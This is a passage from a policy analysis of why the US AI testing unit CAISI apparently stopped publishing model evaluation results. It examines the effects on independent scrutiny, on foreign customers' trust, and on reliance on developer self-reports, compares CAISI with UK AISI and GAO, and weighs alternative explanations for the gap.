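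Secret results still get some checking, because CAISI's colleagues in the TRAINS taskforce can read them, and perhaps UK AISI can too. But these readers are few, they often use the same methods, and some work for the officials who want the answer. Secrecy excludes most of the people with a motive to prove a tester wrong, whose criticism is very useful. For example, when GAO published its chatbot tests, the companies it had criticized looked for flaws in its methods and found real ones, including the lack of a comparison group.

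#### Trust

The five senators warned that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if they saw American ones as subject to a "black-box" process in Washington. They were writing about sudden restrictions on access, but the same concern would apply to withheld test results. A hospital in Brazil choosing between an American model and Kimi K3 can read the U.S. government's view of Kimi K3 but nothing comparable about the American model. The hospital might assume the best about the American model or suspect that Washington is hiding something. The senators offered no evidence that customers have switched for this reason.

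While CAISI is not publishing results, Americans have to rely more on what developers choose to publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by firms they select. That is overstated, since UK AISI publishes its own findings and GAO tested four chatbots without asking permission. But GAO tested each chatbot only once, and UK AISI needs the companies' cooperation to get early access to a model.

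### What the comparison can't prove

Even without White House intervention, CAISI might not have published as much as UK AISI, which has far more money and staff. Writing a public report takes weeks of a specialist's time, and a small team with unreleased models waiting to be tested might well choose to start on the next model instead.

CAISI's mandate includes helping American AI companies compete abroad, which gives it a reason to publish on Chinese models and say little about American ones. UK AISI's best-known findings concern foreign companies, so a damaging report is less of a political problem for British ministers. Even Google DeepMind, the largest AI developer in London, has an American owner.

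Public output also shows only part of each body's work. CAISI could be sending excellent reports to the NSA every week, and UK AISI could be publishing its least important findings.

Comparing CAISI's record before and after June is a fairer test. NIST's list of CAISI news shows two assessments of particular models, seven months apart, between the unit's renaming in 2025 and the halt. Seven months have now passed since the second, with one joint report in that time, so the current gap could be CAISI's ordinary pace. A gap that lasts well into 2027, while new models keep coming out and the testers keep working, would be much harder to explain without the instruction.
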